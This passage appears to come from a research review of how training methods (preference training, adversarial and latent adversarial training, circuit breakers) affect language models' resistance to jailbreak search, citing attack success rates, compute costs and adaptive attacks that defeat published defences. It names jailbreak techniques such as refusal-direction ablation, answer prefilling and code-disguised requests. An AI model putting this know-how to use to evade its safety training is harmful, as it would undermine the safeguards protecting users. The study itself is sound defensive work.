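ORPO, which learns from preference pairs, had the lowest attack success rate on every model. It also refused fewer harmless prompts than plain imitation did, so greater caution can't explain why it resisted attacks better than imitation. Written-out reasoning reduced attack success less than ORPO did, but it almost eliminated Gemma's refusals of harmless prompts.

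Nguyen and colleagues also looked for three properties that they think safe training should have. Refusal should not depend on a few components, steering a model towards safety should not damage its abilities, and small targeted edits should be able to correct its behaviour. None of the nine trained models they tested had all three. On Gemma, ORPO spread refusal fairly evenly over the components they examined, but editing a single attention head did not correct the model's over-refusal. On Llama, moderate steering towards refusal cut the MMLU accuracy of the version trained by plain imitation from 35.5% to 16.5%, and it hurt the other two versions as well. These results don't prove that the properties conflict, and because the prompts were fixed, they can't show which model would be hardest to search against.

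*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks on Tülu-3-8B needed less computation after preference training. It measured the computation, in TFLOPs (trillions of arithmetic operations), that an attack used before succeeding on half of 200 requests, with at most ten steps per request. It tested the model after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training with DPO, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. An attack using a small set of templates and encodings needed 52 TFLOPs after fine-tuning, 41 after DPO and 26 after reinforcement learning. An attack in which another model rewrites the requests never succeeded on half of them after fine-tuning, but did so with 80 TFLOPs after DPO and 72 after reinforcement learning.

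Preference training can strengthen or weaken refusal depending on the data, which probably explains why the two results differ. Nguyen and colleagues included safety pairs for 4,000 harmful prompts, whereas Tülu's later training stages focused largely on general usefulness and skill.

Even reinforcement learning aimed at safety had mixed effects when Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version trained this way. Rewriting took about 40% more compute, and its success rate after ten steps fell from 98% to 75%. But the success rate of gradient-guided search rose from 36% to 67%. By the paper's formula, a single pass of its judge should take about 30 TFLOPs, which is more than some of the totals it reports, so the ranking of the models is more reliable than the absolute compute figures.

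### Training against attacks

Adversarial training adds attacked examples to a model's training data. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) did this in rounds. In each round, they attacked a random sample of the training data, usually with gradient-guided search, and added 200 attacked examples to a growing pool. They then trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples and attacked the updated model. The models ranged from 7.6 million to nearly 12 billion parameters, and most were classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for every model size.

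The protection did not extend to every kind of attack. In training, the added text always came at the end of the prompt. When the researchers moved it to a point 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their robustness and smaller ones kept less. When they moved it to the start, no model kept much. This fits the view of refusal as a learned boundary that training repairs only near its examples, although training seems to repair a wider area in larger models. Training against suffixes of random tokens, the crudest attack Howe and colleagues used, gave larger models little protection from gradient-guided search.

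Increasing model size alone did not reliably make search harder. Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation. For a model of fixed size, doubling the computation used for training less than doubled the computation an attacker needed. If the attacker's computation grew with the square root of the defender's, for example, the defender would need four times as much to double the attacker's. Larger models shifted this balance towards the defender, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues.

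A defender only has to train once, though, while an attacker uses more compute for each example. On the spam task, adversarial training with 0.001% of pretraining compute cut one attack's success rate from 50% to under 10%. The attack used 0.0001% of pretraining compute per example, so attacking ten examples took as much compute as the adversarial training.

Among chat models, Ehghaghi and colleagues found that gradient-guided search needed 20 times as much computation on Qwen2.5-7B as on the 0.5B version. Most of the increase comes from running a larger model, which has about 14 times as many parameters and so needs roughly 14 times as much computation per step. The template attack, which takes little computation, needed only 2.8 times as much on the larger model as on the smaller one.

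Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's activations instead of its prompts. An optimiser looks for a small change $\delta$ to the activations that makes the model behave as badly as possible, and training then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well anyway:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L(\theta;\,x,y,\delta)\Big].$$

Here $L$ is the loss for request $x$ and target response $y$, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. The method might protect against prompts nobody has thought of yet, because it doesn't need examples of them. It might also spread refusal over more directions, since a small disturbance could otherwise disable refusal.

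In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found instead that latent adversarial training concentrated the differences between Llama-2-7B's activations for harmful and harmless requests along fewer axes. After this training, two axes accounted for about 75% of the variation in these differences, compared with 54% in the original chat model and 49% in a version trained against disturbances to the token vectors.

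Abbas and colleagues then ablated each model's own refusal direction. The model given latent adversarial training still refused 16.9% of harmful requests, the original model 20.4%, and the third version 38.1%. The first two figures differ by no more than sampling error, so the training did not protect against ablation, but it may not have made ablation more effective either.

This concentration does not seem to make search easier, so here too, dependence on one direction does not reliably predict how hard search is. In tests by Xie and colleagues, latent adversarial training cut the success rate of gradient-guided search on Llama-3-8B from 24% to 2%, but ablating the trained model's own refusal direction still worked 91% of the time.

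Circuit-breaker training pushes the activations that accompany harmful text away from their usual values and leaves those for harmless text alone, so a model that begins a harmful answer tends to break down into gibberish. Xie and colleagues found that on Llama-3-8B this cut the success rate of gradient-guided search to zero and that of supplying the opening of the answer from 86.8% to 0.6%. Requests disguised as code still succeeded 45.7% of the time. They also report that the model's GSM8K maths score fell from 75% to 43%, but they list the same MMLU and GSM8K scores for Mistral-7B with circuit breakers, which suggests a copying error.

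### How published defences fare against adaptive attacks

Determined attackers can often break a defence even when the paper introducing it reported a low attack success rate. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks chosen and tuned for each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The researchers checked the successes by hand to rule out attacks that had only fooled an automatic judge.

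Three of the 12 defences change how the model is trained:

| Defence | Aim | Adaptive attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | refuse harmful requests | reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | resist prompt injection | reinforcement learning | every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | resist prompt injection | evolutionary search | 96% |

MetaSecAlign's own paper had reported a 2% success rate against a fixed set of attacks. In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model proposes prompts and updates its own weights according to how well they work, so it is far from crude search. The evolutionary search is closer, although a language model suggests the changes. Only circuit breakers concern refusal, so the table doesn't show that crude search defeats refusal training. (The same search also beat three of four separate filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth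 71% of the time.)

Nasr and colleagues did not test recovery training, curriculum training, dropout of attention heads or random removal of the refusal direction, but their results are a good reason to treat the low rates for those methods as provisional. They argue that training on a fixed collection of attacks doesn't generalise to new ones. In image recognition, only adversarial training that finds new attacks throughout training has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it used. Howe and colleagues' adversarially trained classifiers showed the same limit when the added text moved to the start of the prompt.

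On a selected subset of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while more than 500 human participants together succeeded in every case. A defence that withstands automated search may therefore still be vulnerable to human attackers.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computation and did not ask how much each success required. A defence can fail such a test even if it makes crude search take a hundred times as much computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim to make attacks so demanding that they stop being worthwhile. Nasr and colleagues set a higher standard, under which a defence is not secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. For explaining crude search, the amount of computation an attack needs is more informative than whether it eventually succeeds, because a training change that multiplies that amount by 100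 has altered something the search relied on, even if a well-funded attacker can still afford it.

### Measuring the cost of search fairly

Tests with few tries can rank defences in the wrong order, as they can with attacks. Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of answering any harmful request on each independent try. One defence cuts this chance to 0.1% for every request. Another cuts it to zero for half of the requests and leaves the other half unchanged. After 10 tries per request, attacks succeed on about 1.0% of requests under the first defence and 4.8% under the second, so the first looks much better. After 10,000 tries, the first has failed on practically every request, while the second still protects half of them.

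Ten steps per request, as in *Risk Under Pressure*, are therefore too few to judge resistance to crude search. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* reports one of the few results for a large number of tries, a fall in the success rate from 98% to 14% at 7,200 tries. If every request had the same chance of success on each try, training made that chance about 26 times smaller. But training may equally have made most requests almost impossible and hardly changed the rest. Success rates at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tries would help distinguish these cases.

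The attacker should also know how the defence works and be able to adapt the search to it. For example, many searches score a prompt by how likely the model is to begin its answer agreeably, but after recovery training the model can begin that way and still refuse later. A search may then fail because its score is misleading, even though successful prompts are no rarer than before. An adapted search would score more of the answer and use a judge that can tell a harmless response from a harmful one.

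Over-refusal has to stay the same across the comparison, because a model can lower its attack success rate just by refusing more. Suppose a model refuses when an internal signal exceeds a threshold. The signal is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 3 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. With the threshold at 2, the model answers 16% of harmful requests and refuses 2.3% of harmless ones. With the threshold at 1, it answers 2.3% of harmful requests and refuses 16% of harmless ones. Attack success falls by a factor of seven, but the model is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

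In results from Xie and colleagues, Llama-3-8B had an over-refusal rate of 39.5% after plain refusal training and 40.5% after recovery training with random ablation at $p=0.7$. Gradient-guided search succeeded 62% of the time against the first model and 2% against the second. Because the two over-refusal rates are nearly equal, extra caution can't explain this difference.
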